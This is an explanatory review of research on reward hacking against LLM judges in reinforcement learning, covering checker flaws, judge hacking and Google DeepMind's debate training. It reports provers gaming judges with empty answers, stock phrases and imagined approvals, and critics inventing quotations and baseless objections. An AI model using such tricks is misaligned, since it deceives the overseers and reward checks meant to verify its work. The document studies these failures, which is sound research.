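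The two words led to different results because they appear in different kinds of answers. Egashira and colleagues measured how much better or worse than average the answers containing a given phrase truly were. If the phrase was common at the start and its answers were worse than average, rewarding it made accuracy collapse. If its answers were better than average, accuracy usually rose and then stalled. Phrases that were rare and came with poor answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

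The checker's error rate before training was a poor guide to how accurate the models would become. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the models' accuracy leveled off. When the researchers made it accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

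If the judge accepts undecided solutions by default, anything that makes it undecided, such as a skipped step, works like the rewarded word. Such features are probably common in a prover's early solutions and more common in the flawed ones, the same combination that led to collapse. If the judge rejects undecided solutions by default, these features work like English in the first experiment, and the prover can learn to avoid them, as the helpful prover in OpenAI's prover-verifier game did by writing more clearly.

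The prover cannot avoid some false rejections, however. If the judge can never confirm a solution in some field, every attempt earns 0 and the prover learns nothing about that field. False rejections are likely to be most common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

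A prover learns to exploit a judge's flaw only if it can trigger the flaw often enough for training to reinforce it. In another case from the same review, incomplete software tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

Language models used as judges often have such flaws. Exploiting them to gain approval without correct work is called judge hacking. One judge approved answers that merely sounded like the start of an argument, and 94% of the prover's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the prover submitted empty answers. Changing the reward for undecided cases would not have helped if these judges were confident in their verdicts. Having the judge reason before scoring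 does not reliably prevent hacking either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a model trained against such a judge can learn to deceive stronger judges too.

Occasional accurate verdicts limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker at every tenth training step, models that would have leveled off kept improving. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step. The models usually kept using the rewarded word but learned to combine it with correct answers.

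### Google DeepMind's debate training

Adding a critic is another way to keep a prover from exploiting the judge, and it doesn't require known correct answers during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), using problems similar to those in a selective American high-school competition. The prover was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The prover's accuracy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

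The researchers compared three kinds of training:

1. **Judge alone.** The prover writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
2. **Debate.** A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, and the judge reads both before deciding. The critic is the same model as the prover with different instructions, and training improves it in both roles.
3. **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the known one. This shows roughly how well the prover could do with a perfect judge.

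The judge had to choose between the prover and the critic, so it could not declare a solution undecided. But it gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the prover's reward was the share in its favor. Six votes out of eight earned the prover 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the votes split evenly, the prover earned 0.5. In practice, then, an undecided case earned a fraction, at least when the judge's doubt made its verdicts disagree.

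At its best point in training, the prover solved 72.6% of new problems with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. The gain of 2.1 points is small, and the stated probability of 99.87% that debate is better is too high, because the calculation treats attempts at the same question as independent. The researchers ran the judge-alone version three times, debate four times with slightly different settings, and the version with true answers once.

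The larger difference came after the prover's accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the prover's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. With debate, the verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer, and the prover stayed near its best. This matters most when there are no known answers, because the developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

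When trained without a critic, the prover learned to add passages to its solutions written as if the judge or the critic were approving them. About 90% of its solutions contained these passages by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order. The secretary always types the top letter, and by lunch letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The prover assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is the first one typed in the afternoon, which gives 128 orders. It then added a long series of imagined approvals from the judge and the critic. But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive later in the afternoon, and the right answer is 704. The judge repeated the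 prover's assumption and accepted the solution.

The researchers suspect that judge hacking spreads easily because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while each mathematical skill helps with only some. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the prover with true answers earned much less reward on new problems than on the ones it had practiced. The gap was smaller with the judge alone.

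The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the prover's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the prover reply to the critique made the weaker judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the prover's accuracy nearly to the level it had reached in debates with the normal judge, where the reply made no difference.

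### When the critic exploits the judge

The results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In early experiments without the limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case, because length swayed the judge. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the prover's accuracy collapsed. They point out that the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack after seeing the solution, while the prover has to prepare for any attack.

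The formula for the learning signal explains the collapse. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 99% of flawed solutions and 95% of correct ones. The judge then accepts hardly any flawed solutions, but the signal is only 0.04. If the critic gets every solution rejected, the signal is zero, just as it was under default acceptance once the prover had hidden all its flaws. Unlike a prover, a critic gains from rejections, so a judge that rejects whenever it has doubts gives the critic a reason to create them.

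In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be honest by confirming correct solutions and raising only serious flaws. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely accepted a solution as correct, because it was rewarded only for votes against the prover. It pointed out steps the prover had skipped, but it criticized minor points in the wording of the problem too. Under the 150-word limit, it also used bold type and emphatic language.

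Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behavior because they keep only the prover's first solution after training and discard the debate. A critic that lies does no harm if the prover still learns to solve problems. They are less comfortable with the hundred-word limit. It stops the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it may leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw, and so may let flawed solutions go undetected.

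Wells and co-authors also trained a prover and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, in a study that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The prover became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with baseless objections and judge hacking got worse. The two results are compatible, since the prover can still learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions if the judge rejects flawed ones more often. The conditions also differed. The model that Wells and co-authors used could already solve most of the problems, and its hidden reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), which may have left it room to improve.

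The judge may be the main obstacle to a better critic. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately with true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

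In preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, debates in which the judge could declare a draw did no better than the judge alone. How the reward is divided in a draw could matter. If each side gets half, the side that expects to lose gains by confusing the judge, whether it is a prover with a flawed solution or a critic facing a correct one. Giving neither side anything would remove that gain, but an honest prover would then lose its reward whenever the critic confused the judge.
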